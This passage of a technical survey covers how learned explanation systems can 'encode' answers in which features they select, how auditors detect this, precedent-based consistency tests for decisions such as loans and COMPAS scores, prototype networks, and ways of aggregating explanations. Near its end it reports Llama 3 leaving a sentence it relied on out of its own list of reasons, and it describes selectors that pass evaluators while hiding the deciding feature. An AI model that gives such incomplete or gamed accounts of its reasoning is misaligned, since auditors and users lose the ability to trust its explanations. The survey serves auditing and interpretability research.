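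Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this behaviour. If the input fully determines the output, and there are at least as many features as possible outputs, the best solution never selects more than one feature. This is because the choice of a single feature can identify any output, and each additional feature adds a penalty of λ. If the output is partly random, the selection can encode probabilities instead. With 20 features there are more than a million possible selections, and each can stand for a different probability.

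L2X was trained to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. When its selector could show only one pixel per image, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The value of a single pixel is nowhere near enough to tell ten digits apart, so the information had to come from which pixel the selector chose.

### Checking with an independent evaluator

Training a new model to predict the output from the selected features does not detect encoding, because the new model can learn the code too. If its training data includes only height for every pneumonia patient and only hair colour for every other patient, it will be as accurate as the original predictor.

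Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, an evaluator that never trains on the selector's choices. It trains on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, and it learns how likely each output is given the visible values. Because the hiding is random, which features are visible carries no information about the output. The auditor then gives the evaluator the features that the selector picked. If the explanation contains real evidence, the evaluator should be about as accurate as the original predictor.

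They also used this idea to repair the training. In their method REAL-X, the predictor learns from randomly hidden features, like the evaluator, and the selector has to find features that are useful to it. As a control they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains both networks together. These are the results on digits, where a model with access to every pixel reached 97.8%:

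| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the evaluator did hardly better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X, so its result suggests that joint training causes the problem.

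The same happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but the evaluator was right only 54.0% of the time on the same parts of the images. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods by whether their selections for 50 X-rays showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. This ranking measures whether a doctor could use the selected regions, not whether the model used them. The evaluator's scores are better evidence of encoding, but the two measures agree here.

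### The feature that decides which reasons apply

Even if every selected feature is relevant, something important can be missing. Suppose a lender's system approves employees if they have a long work history, and self-employed people if they have large savings. Half of the applicants are self-employed, half have a long work history and half have large savings, and these facts are independent of one another. A selector trained with the objective above would probably produce these explanations:

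| Applicant | Decision | Feature shown |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a long work history | approve | long work history |
| Employee with a short work history | decline | short work history |
| Self-employed with large savings | approve | large savings |
| Self-employed with small savings | decline | small savings |

A complete explanation would also include the type of employment. But the selector shows a work history only for employees, so the predictor can infer employment type from which feature is shown. The predictor is always right with just one feature, and showing a second would add a penalty of λ, so none of the explanations include employment type.

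A lender declined a self-employed applicant with a long work history and small savings, citing the savings. It approved an employee with the same savings and work history, citing the work history. Both explanations are accurate, but neither explains why the two decisions differed.

Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control-flow feature. They prove that the best solution to the training objective leaves it out if each branch of the decision depends on a different set of features. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will survive, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector would show the relevant image but not the troponin result that determined which image mattered.

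To test this, they generated three datasets with eleven random features each. In every dataset, the sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas produced the output, so a correct explanation always had to include it. This is how often each method did so:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24% | 31% | 62% |
| INVASE | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

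In theory, L2X and INVASE should never have selected the branching feature. Jethani and colleagues think INVASE did so because its training was imperfect, and L2X because its quota sometimes exceeded the number of features it needed. REAL-X had a perfect score but selected slightly more irrelevant features, which made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

Ellinson and colleagues found that a selector can also hide a branching feature when the branches share features. Suppose a long work history helped employees but counted against the self-employed. Showing only the work history would not reveal which rule applied. But the selector could show employment type only for the self-employed, so that a missing value would mean "employee". The explanation would then leave out employment type, the branching feature, for the half of applicants who are employees, with no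 loss of accuracy.

In their own tests, which also had two equally common branches, INVASE identified the branching feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Adding the missing branching feature to INVASE's explanations by hand raised the share of important features they included to above 99%. Nearly all of INVASE's omissions were therefore of the branching feature, which determines which other features matter.

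### How reliable are the evaluator's scores?

A system can get good scores from EVAL-X and still encode. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed this with a classifier of film reviews that was right 92.5% of the time. For each review, they picked the words most typical of reviews that had received the same verdict from the classifier. These words depended only on the verdict and revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached it. Yet EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% with a hundred.

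Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching the review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the right verdict. Keeping the evaluator secret only partly prevents this. Hsia and colleagues trained four approximate copies of the evaluator, picked words by majority vote, and still got accuracies of 80% to 91%.

The lending example has a similar weakness, although nobody is trying to cheat. An evaluator that receives only "long work history" can't tell whether the applicant is an employee or self-employed. All employees with a long work history get a loan, but only half of self-employed people with one do, so the evaluator gives approval a probability of 75%. It therefore guesses "approve", which is right every time the selector shows a long work history. The evaluator is right in 100% of cases, just like the predictor, so the explanation appears to leave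 nothing out.

This probably happened in the experiments too. On the first synthetic dataset, L2X omitted the branching feature in three quarters of cases, but its predictor was right 67.1% of the time and the evaluator was right 68.4% of the time. An auditor should therefore look at the evaluator's probabilities as well as its accuracy. In the lending example, the evaluator gives a probability of 75% to outcomes that always occur.

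Puli and colleagues turn this gap into a definition. An explanation encodes if

P(y | x_S = a, the selector chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S = a)

In words, people with the displayed values have different chances of an outcome depending on whether the selector chose to display them. For "long work history", the probability of approval is 100% on the left and 75% on the right. In a system with non-random decisions, these are respectively the consistency and sufficiency of a rationale for approval. So if an auditor finds that a rationale is much more consistent than sufficient, the choice of rationale conveys information that its content does not.

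Their definition also helps explain how EVAL-X can be both sound and easy to game. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode, if the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the actual output. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score, so their results don't contradict the proof. But many explanations fall short of the best possible score, and among those, one that encodes can beat one that does not. If the lender may show only one feature, the scores are as follows, where 0 is perfect:

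| What the selector shows | EVAL-X score | Score with a penalty for encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Work history or savings, depending on employment type | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| Always work history | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Always employment type | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The last column follows STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose instead. It subtracts a multiple (20 in their experiments) of the information that the selector's choice adds about the output once the displayed values are known. A selector that always shows the same feature adds no information through its choice, so it receives no penalty. STRIPE-X has to estimate this information with trained models, and a bad estimate can wrongly penalize a selector whose choice adds none.

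Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X itself encodes when it may select only one feature. In their simulation, its explanations omitted the branching feature and showed only the one that mattered in that branch for at least 80% of inputs. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, it did this for every picture. REAL-X's perfect results on the synthetic data therefore depended on being allowed to select the branching feature as well. A lender that limited every letter to one principal reason would prevent any method from showing both features.

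### Methods that prevent encoding

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives an exact condition for a selector to reveal nothing beyond the values it shows. The probability of each selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. The lending system fails this condition because it shows the work history when the applicant is an employee, but does not show the applicant's employment status.

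Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by selecting features in steps:

1. All features start hidden, so the probabilities for the first selection are the same for everyone.
2. The selector receives the values of the features revealed so far, and nothing else.
3. It either stops or reveals more features.
4. It can never hide a feature again.

In the lending example, the shortest accurate route is to reveal employment type and then either work history or savings. The explanation for the first applicant in the table becomes "employee, long work history", in that order, so a reader can also follow how one fact led to the next. However, a feature stays in the explanation even if it turns out to be useless. SUWR also doesn't limit how complicated the predictor is, so a reader may know exactly which features it used and still not understand what it did with them.

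Hide&Seek, the 2026 method from Ellinson and colleagues, keeps the joint training but changes the placeholder to a value drawn at random from the same feature's values in the data. A hidden age of 52 might become 31, which the predictor can't easily distinguish from the applicant's real age. In their tests, Hide&Seek identified the branching feature in a median of 100% of cases and ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

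Hide&Seek's guarantee is weaker than SUWR's. Encoding is impossible only if the random values are plausible given the visible ones, but Hide&Seek draws each feature's random value separately, so it could give a 19-year-old a 30-year work history. It also mixes part of each real value with part of a random one, and counts a feature as selected if it keeps more than half of the real value. A feature listed as unselected can therefore still influence the output somewhat.

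Real lending data are also harder than synthetic data because their features overlap. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers and generated artificial outcomes with age as the branching feature. Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the important features, REAL-X 48% to 79% and INVASE 58% to 80%. But 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. If a lender used it to write letters with three reasons each, about one reason per letter might have nothing to do with the decision.

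### Selecting words from a text

The same design appeared in text classification two years before L2X. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces it to work by Lei and colleagues in 2016. In that work, the selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale, and the classifier receives only the words the selector picks.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes three requirements that Yu and colleagues added in 2019. The selected words must be enough to classify the text, the remaining words must not reveal the answer, and the selection should consist of a few connected passages. To enforce the second requirement, another network tries to classify the text from the remaining words, and the selector learns to make that network fail.

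A test on the remaining features can catch a selector that shows only punctuation, because the real evidence is still in the rest of the text, but it does not catch a missing branching feature. Without an employee's work history, their savings and employment type do not help predict whether they got the loan, so the lending explanations would pass. Puli and colleagues prove that two existing tests of this kind give the best possible score to an explanation that omits a branching feature.

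Encoding also occurs in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review for which the selector's whole rationale was a full stop. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones, it creates a correlation that wasn't in the data. The predictor then learns to treat full stops as a positive sign, which rewards the selector for picking them from positive reviews.

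In another experiment, a selector chose 10% of each review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. So the fragments contained little real evidence, and the first predictor had learned something else. Some of that was probably memorisation, because the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. The experiment shows that a predictor readily uses meaningless patterns, but it is weaker evidence that selectors create them.

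To fix this, Liu and colleagues train an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to associate a full stop with positive reviews, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat whatever the attacker picks as uninformative. They report better results than other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

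Dai and Goebel address a different problem: small models are bad at finding good rationales. They train a small model to imitate both the rationales and the predictions of a larger one, which makes the small model more accurate on film reviews and images. But they still train each model's selector and predictor together and replace unselected features with zeros, the combination that allows encoding. If the large model's choice of words carried a code, the small one could learn it too.

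A language model can leave a control-flow feature out of its explanation even when there is no selector. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a model from 2024, to judge the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but not the second sentence, although it needed that sentence to know which adjective described the film.

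### What an auditor has to check besides the explanations

An auditor who reads only the explanations cannot find encoding, since every explanation in the lending example is accurate. The auditor also has to examine how the system chooses them.

An auditor who can choose the queries can easily test the condition from Oosterhuis and colleagues by changing a feature that the explanation does not mention and resubmitting the file. If changing "employee" to "self-employed" switches the explanation from work history to savings, employment type affected the choice of explanation and should have been in it. For a file with 20 features and a one-feature explanation, testing each unmentioned feature once takes 19 further queries. The test can miss features that matter only in combination. If the selector is random, the auditor also has to repeat each query and compare how often each explanation appears.

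An auditor with only a sample of decisions can compare the consistency and sufficiency of each common rationale. An auditor with enough past cases can train an evaluator on cases with randomly hidden features, preferably keeping its details from the lender. Both methods can show that something is missing, but not which feature it is.

The developer should also disclose whether it trained the selector and predictor together, what the system substitutes for hidden values, and how many features an explanation may contain. A limit of one feature is a warning sign in any system with branches. Restricting the selector to a fixed rulebook reduces the number of signals it can send, but its choice of rule can still carry information.

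These checks are also worth running on explainers that developers apply to a finished model. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) tested twelve methods that score the importance of each input, including a version of SHAP. The tests used small logic problems for which the researchers could work out every valid line of reasoning, and they showed that the order of the scores could contain information about the correct answer. The risk is probably greatest where one model learns to write explanations and another learns to use them, as in some systems that describe a model's internal activations in words.

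## Can past cases keep decisions consistent without a rule?

Past cases can keep decisions consistent to some extent. If a lender approved one applicant and then declines another whose file is at least as good in every respect, an auditor can object without knowing the lender's rule. The auditor is comparing files and decisions, so the objection holds even if every applicant received a different explanation, or one that left out the fact that mattered. But past cases do not settle the many files that are better than an earlier one in some respects and worse in others.

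Courts in common law countries such as England and the United States rely partly on past cases to keep decisions consistent. Prakken (2025) points out in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* that law often has no clear rules for classifying a situation, only factors, which are tentative reasons for or against a conclusion. Judges weigh the factors in individual cases, and those cases become precedents. Researchers in AI and law have developed a formal theory of precedential constraint, the requirement that a new decision not contradict past decisions.

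### Factors and precedents

Much of the theory grew out of programs that generated arguments about trade secrets. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists the 26 factors used by one such program, CATO, with 13 for each side. For example, the company suing has a stronger case if the defendant bribed an employee to get the information, and a weaker one if anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. A case consists of the factors present and the outcome, and a case base is a set of such cases.

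The philosopher John Horty's result model specifies when a past case decides a new one. Suppose the past case had factors P in favour of its outcome and factors Q against it, and the new situation has P′ and Q′. The new case must have the same outcome if

P ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q

A past case determines the outcome of a new one if the new case has everything that supported the earlier outcome and nothing against it that the earlier case didn't also have. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a judge who granted bail to someone with strong community ties and no apparent risk of reoffending, but no history of appearing for trial. The judge must then also grant bail to a defendant who has the same ties, the same low risk, and a history of appearing.

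The same test applies to loans. Applicants A and D are the lender's past cases, and K, L and M are new:

| Applicant | For approval | Against approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | high debt ratio | declined |
| D | long job record | high debt ratio | approved |
| K | long job record, large savings | high debt ratio | must be approved |
| L | large savings | high debt ratio | open |
| M | long job record, large savings | high debt ratio | declined, which contradicts D |

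K has everything that D had and also large savings, so the lender must approve K. L lacks D's job record but has savings that A lacked, so neither D's approval nor A's refusal covers L, and the lender may decide either way.

If the lender declines M, the case base becomes inconsistent, meaning it requires both outcomes for the same file. If another applicant had exactly D's factors, D's approval would require the lender to approve them, while M's refusal would require it to decline them, because they have the same high debt ratio as M and less in their favour. The consistency score of Dasgupta and colleagues compares people who received the same explanation, so a lender could have a perfect score and still contradict itself in this way over D and M.

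### When the stated reason also binds

The result model does not use explanations. Horty's reason model includes them by recording, for each case, the factors that the decision-maker considered sufficient. This reason, R, can be smaller than P and replaces it in the condition above, so a new case must have the same outcome if R ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q.

Suppose the lender approves K and writes that it did so "because of large savings". Under the result model, the lender is obliged to approve only those later applicants who have both savings and a job record like K's. Under the reason model, savings alone outweigh a high debt ratio, so the lender must also approve L. If it had cited both the savings and the job record, it could still have approved or rejected L. The lender can therefore keep more freedom in later cases by citing every favourable fact, which is the incentive Schauer described for courts.

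Bench-Capon shows the same effect in a real dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The recipe was easy to duplicate, but its owner had taken security measures and the product was unique. The court held that the recipe could be a trade secret. Under the result model, a later company without a unique product could not rely on this decision, because uniqueness might have changed the outcome. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed the question. Bench-Capon therefore reads the decision to mean that security measures alone can outweigh ease of duplication, so many more companies can use it as a precedent.

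### What an auditor can do with the test

To apply the result model, an auditor needs the files, the decisions, and a list of factors that shows which way each one counts. The auditor doesn't need the AI system's weights or its explanations, and can work with a sample of past decisions.

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) proved that a case base is consistent in the result model exactly when some classifier fits all the past decisions and never reverses a decision because a file has changed in that decision's favour. The classifier may leave some files undecided. So a consistent record shows that the lender could have been following a sensible fixed rule, although nobody has to find it. Usually many such rules fit, and they give different decisions in open cases like L.

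The test applies to fewer pairs of files as the list of factors grows. Suppose half of all files contain each factor, independently of the others. The chance that one file is at least as favourable as another on all n factors is then (3/4)ⁿ. A sample of 1,000 files contains about 500,000 pairs. With 20 factors, about 3,000 of these pairs would have one file at least as favourable as the other on every factor. With 50 factors, there would probably be one such pair or none. Real factors overlap, which makes more pairs comparable, but a lender with long, detailed files still has many ways to say that two applicants differ.

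An auditor who can submit files can create comparable pairs instead of waiting for them, by taking an approved file, increasing the savings and resubmitting it. If the lender declines the new version, it has contradicted its earlier decision.

### Disputed factors and contradictory precedents

People can disagree about whether a factor is present. CATO has one factor for companies that took security measures and another for companies that took none. Bench-Capon explains that a company with inadequate measures may have neither factor, so someone must judge what is adequate. He also warns that his own breakdown of the cases into factors is for illustration and that nobody should rely on it in court.

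A lender could exploit this. To defend refusing M, it might argue that M's ten years in one job included a long unpaid break and so do not count as a long job record. The refusal would then no longer appear to conflict with the decision on D. An auditor can make this harder by fixing the list of factors in advance and having someone who has not seen the decisions record which factors each file contains.

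The test also does not show whether a factor is acceptable. If the lender counted a neighbourhood against every applicant who lived there, its decisions could be perfectly consistent and still unfair.

Real case bases may already contain contradictions. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with three trade secret cases. In all three, the company had taken security measures and its product could be reverse-engineered:

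| Case | Company disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant used deception | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | company wins |
| 2 | no | yes | company loses |
| 3 | yes | yes | undecided |

The first company won, and the second lost despite having a stronger case. The third company's case is stronger than the first's but weaker than the second's, so it must win under the first precedent and lose under the second.

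Common law courts usually resolve conflicts between precedents by following the more recent decision of the higher court. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) also excludes decisions that a court has since overruled or that a court made in ignorance of a binding precedent. Horty suggested a more modest duty for inconsistent case bases, which is that a new decision should not add further conflicts.

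A lender could adopt similar priorities by letting its credit committee overrule a loan officer, or by letting a dated policy change supersede earlier decisions. This would help an auditor tell a deliberate change from a lapse. But a model trained on past decisions usually learns from all of them at once, including those a committee would have overruled.

In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) compared ways of handling contradictory training cases. Their classifier starts from a default outcome and lets a more specific case override a more general one. They ran it on COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, after simplifying the records so that some people had identical descriptions but opposite outcomes. Keeping the contradictory cases gave an average accuracy of 49% across settings, removing them gave 57%, and replacing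 them with the majority outcome gave 64%. With the best settings, the classifier was about 66% accurate, compared with 67% to 68% for decision trees.

Taking the majority outcome among cases with the same description makes sense for prediction, but it is a bad way to prepare data for an audit. If nine applicants with the same description got a loan and a tenth did not, it hides the tenth applicant's refusal, which is the decision the auditor needs to find.

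### How often do cases conflict in real data?

Files contain numbers as well as yes-or-no facts, so Horty later extended the result model to ordered values. Suppose a judge rated a 30-year-old with five previous offences as high-risk. If youth and previous offences both count toward high risk, the judge must also rate a 24-year-old with ten previous offences as high-risk.

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, wrote software for this version and ran it on several datasets. Each feature needs a direction, and they compared two ways of choosing it from the data. One uses each feature's own correlation with the outcome, and the other uses a regression on all features together. They counted a case as being in conflict if another case required the opposite outcome:

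| Data | Cases | In conflict (correlation) | In conflict (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 40.8% | 4.4% |
| University admission | 500 | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| COMPAS, whether people reoffended | 5,873 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| COMPAS, relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 0% | 0% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 28.9% | 51.5% |

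The outcome recorded for COMPAS was whether each person reoffended within two years, so the high figure does not show that anyone made inconsistent decisions. A few unusual people caused most of the conflict. One was a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no previous offences. By a fortiori reasoning, almost anyone younger or with a longer record should have reoffended too, so her case conflicted with 2,296 of the 2,859 people who did not reoffend. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that her behaviour sets no precedent for anyone else.

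They then reduced the files to age and previous offences and replaced the outcomes with those of a simple rule, and all the conflicts disappeared. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

Six of the 907 relabelled cases determined every outcome that the whole set determined. Van Woerkom and colleagues call such cases landmarks, because no other case requires their outcome. One landmark, a 24-year-old with three previous offences whom the rule puts at low risk, determines the outcome for everyone who is at least as old and has no more offences. An auditor can therefore learn what the past decisions require by reading only the landmarks. However, the rule predicts that an 80-year-old with six previous offences will reoffend, and the cases don't determine this outcome, because the oldest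 landmark with a high-risk label is 75.

### Conflicts that are not real

The test can find conflicts where there are none. It did so in the welfare dataset, where a fixed written rule produced every outcome. The benefit pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient. A greater distance can therefore hurt an in-patient claim but help an out-patient one, while the result model requires distance to count in the same direction for everyone.

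The type of patient is a control-flow feature, in the terms used in research on learned feature selection. Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested an existing smaller version of the data with only distance, type of patient, age and sex. In that version, a single refused application conflicted with every approved one. When they instead removed distance, type of patient and sex from the original data and adjusted the rule to match, no conflicts remained. The problem is general. For example, heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go.

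A lender with a good model could fail the test for the same reason, since a high debt ratio can count in favour of someone consolidating debts. The auditor should therefore ask the lender to explain any conflict and, if the explanation is plausible, test such loans separately.

The choice of direction matters even without such features. For the phone company's customers, switching from correlation to regression reduced conflicts from 40.8% to 4.4%. In the full welfare data, the two methods disagreed only about distance, and both gave it a weight close to zero, yet the share in conflict was 28.9% with one and 51.5% with the other. Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that taking the directions from the model under examination may be better. That suits an explanation of the model, but in an audit it would excuse a lender whose model had learned to count savings against applicants. The auditor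 should set the directions for facts like savings before the test.

### The COMPAS program's own scores

COMPAS is also the name of the commercial program that scored these defendants. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the program's scores contradicted one another. Because the scores are numbers, past cases set limits on new ones. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one previous offence scored 5, and a 20-year-old man with four previous offences scored 8. If being younger, being male and having more previous offences all raise the risk, a 25-year-old woman with two previous offences must score between 5 and 8 to be consistent with those cases.

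When the researchers chose the directions by hand, nearly all of the 11,671 risk assessments conflicted. The share was still between 93% and 97% when they used only the labels low, medium and high. The developers describe the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs, and a weighted sum cannot produce such conflicts. But the dataset lacks three of these inputs, so two defendants who look alike in it may have had very different histories of violence or work.

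An auditor who sees only part of each file therefore can't tell whether a lender is inconsistent or is using undisclosed facts. To find out, the auditor would need the missing inputs from the lender.

The researchers had nearly all the important inputs for one output, the recommended level of supervision, which depends mainly on the risk scores. Only 16% of these recommendations conflicted when they used the raw scores, and none did when they used the converted scores, which run from 1 to 10. This was suspicious because a correct conversion keeps scores in order, so it can't remove a conflict. They found one man with a raw score of 0.14 and a converted score of 7, and another with a lower raw score of 0.11 but a higher converted score of 8.

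Van Woerkom and colleagues could not establish the cause of the discrepancy. The program may have used several conversion tables, or someone may have entered the data incorrectly. Researchers had studied this dataset intensively for eight years, mostly using the converted scores, apparently without noticing the discrepancy. This is perhaps the method's best result so far, because comparing cases revealed an error without access to the program.

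### Networks that explain by resemblance

In the formal theory, people decide which facts make two cases similar. Neural networks that cite past cases learn their own measure of similarity. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019. It first converts a picture into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. It compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are stored patches from training pictures, and keeps the best match for each prototype. If d is the distance between the prototype and that match, the similarity score is

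log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a match with d = 1 scores 0.7. The network multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total.

Adding up the scores explains the penguin example from Soria and colleagues, in which the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak, pointed to the wrong species. With equal weights, the two weaker emperor penguin matches total 13, more than the beak's 8.

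Some simpler systems do decide by the nearest prototype, and Dasgupta and colleagues discuss how to check such an explanation. Suppose a lender tells applicant A that the most similar of its stored applicants is number 17, whom it declined. A can't verify this without seeing the other stored applicants, since number 40 might be closer. An auditor measuring sufficiency, the share of people covered by an explanation who got the same decision, also needs the whole set to work out whom number 17 covers.

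A distance threshold solves this. If the lender says that number 17 covers every applicant within a distance of 0.2, the auditor needs only number 17's file and the distance formula to tell which applicants are covered. Dasgupta and colleagues note that such a region can be treated like an anchor. Some applicants within 0.2 may be closer to number 40 and get a loan, so the explanation can still be wrong, but the threshold lets the auditor count these exceptions.

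For pictures, the formula for distance is part of the network, and a person sees only two patches that supposedly look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise too faint for people to notice could change which part of a picture matched a ProtoPNet prototype. In 2023, Huang and colleagues used bird pictures with body parts marked by people to measure how many prototypes match the same part across different pictures, and whether the match stays on the same part after small disturbances. A prototype that matches a beak in one picture and a wing in the next gives a reader no stable reason. Huang and colleagues' own network did better on both measures than ProtoPNet and several of its successors, so the problem comes at least partly from how those networks were designed.

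Sacha and colleagues reported in 2024 that parts of a picture outside the highlighted patch can affect its similarity score, because the numbers computed for each patch also depend on its surroundings. In 2025, Baniecki and Biecek showed that a developer could manipulate the prototypes so that pictures of cars appeared as the explanation for a bird classifier's labels. That substitution is easy to spot, but a subtler one could be convincing.

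People also judge similarity differently from the networks. Kim and colleagues found this gap in a 2022 study called HIVE, which asked participants to rate how well prototypes resembled the patches that a network had matched to them. Participants also tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. A plausible pair of pictures is therefore weak evidence for an auditor. A better test is whether pictures that match a prototype equally well get the same label.

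### Precedents for language models

Developers often guide language models with written principles, which leave room for interpretation. In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed supplementing these principles with a case repository. The process starts with questions that people might ask an AI system in one field, such as law. Experts identify the dimensions that should affect the answer, a language model varies the questions along those dimensions, and members of the public judge what a good response would be. The judged cases can then serve as precedents.

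A related method, case law grounding, retrieves similar past decisions and gives them to the person or language model making the next one. Chen and Zhang compared it with written guidelines alone in five groups and communities. In four of the five, decisions that used precedents matched the group's own judgments more closely.

A model may show better agreement without treating its precedents as binding. It may follow a precedent in one case and ignore it in a slightly stronger one, and the retrieval step may miss the precedent that matters most. Horty's models could help auditors test for this, using the experts' dimensions as the list of factors. If the repository has a precedent for explaining a medicine's side effects to an anonymous user, an auditor could add that the user is a nurse and check that the model still answers.

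## Can many separate explanations be combined into one account of the system?

An auditor can often reduce hundreds of explanations to a handful that match a system's outputs in most cases. The combined account gives an answer even for applicant L, whom no earlier decision covered. But it is only as good as the explanations that went into it, and it can be wrong about small groups of people.

Researchers judge a combined account mainly by its fidelity and its coverage. Fidelity is how closely the account's outputs match the system's, whether or not the system is right. Coverage is the share of cases to which at least one of the account's explanations applies.

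### Averaging importance scores

The simplest method is to run an explainer such as SHAP on every file and average each feature's scores. If aᵢ is a feature's score in file i and there are n files, the two usual averages are:

signed average = |(1/n) Σ aᵢ|

absolute average = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ|

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both signed and absolute averages to decide which parts of a dataset to keep. The signed average gives less weight to features whose effect changes direction from case to case, while the absolute average identifies the most active features.

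Suppose four applicants all have high debt ratios and short job histories. SHAP attributes these percentage points of default risk to the two features:

| Purpose of the loan | Debt ratio | Job history |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | +20 | +4 |
| Holiday | +10 | +6 |
| Replacing expensive debts | −20 | +4 |
| Replacing expensive debts | −10 | +6 |
| Signed average | 0 | 5 |
| Absolute average | 15 | 5 |

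The debt ratio moved every applicant's risk by at least 10 points, but its signed average is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. Averaging the absolute values makes the ratio three times as important as job history, but doesn't show whether a high ratio raises or lowers risk.

Global SHAP rankings usually order features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can lead such a ranking and still have no overall direction. This could happen with age if a model gave the youngest and oldest applicants equally high risks. They suggest fitting a linear model to the system's outputs and printing its coefficients and fidelity beside the SHAP scores. Low fidelity would indicate that straight-line effects describe the system badly, but it wouldn't show where an effect changes direction.

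*GRANITE* (2026) instead splits the data into regions where features interact less, which also makes different explainers agree more. Splitting the four applicants by purpose gives averages of +15 and −15 for the debt ratio, which describe the model much better. But each split makes the account longer, and with enough splits the auditor again has one explanation per applicant.

Splitting also can't correct scores that were already misleading. *VARSHAP* (2025) points out that SHAP usually simulates a missing feature by drawing values from the whole dataset. A patient's score may therefore reflect average effects and mislead doctors if that patient differs from the general population.

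### Choosing a few representative explanations

An auditor can also keep a few explanations unchanged and discard the rest. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose them called submodular pick. It assumes that a person has time to read only B explanations:

1. Explain n cases and put the sizes of the weights, without their signs, in a table W with one row per case and one column per feature.
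2. Give each feature j an importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that features used in many explanations count for more.
3. Score any set of cases by adding up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations. This is the set's coverage.
4. Starting with no cases, keep adding the case that raises the score most, until there are B.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. But the step-by-step method, called greedy because it takes the best single step each time, always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee relies on each new explanation adding less to the score the more features a reader has already seen.

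In a toy example with five documents and five words, the method picks the second and fifth documents. The third would add nothing because the second already shows the same words. One word appears in neither of the chosen explanations, so a reader would not learn that the model uses it.

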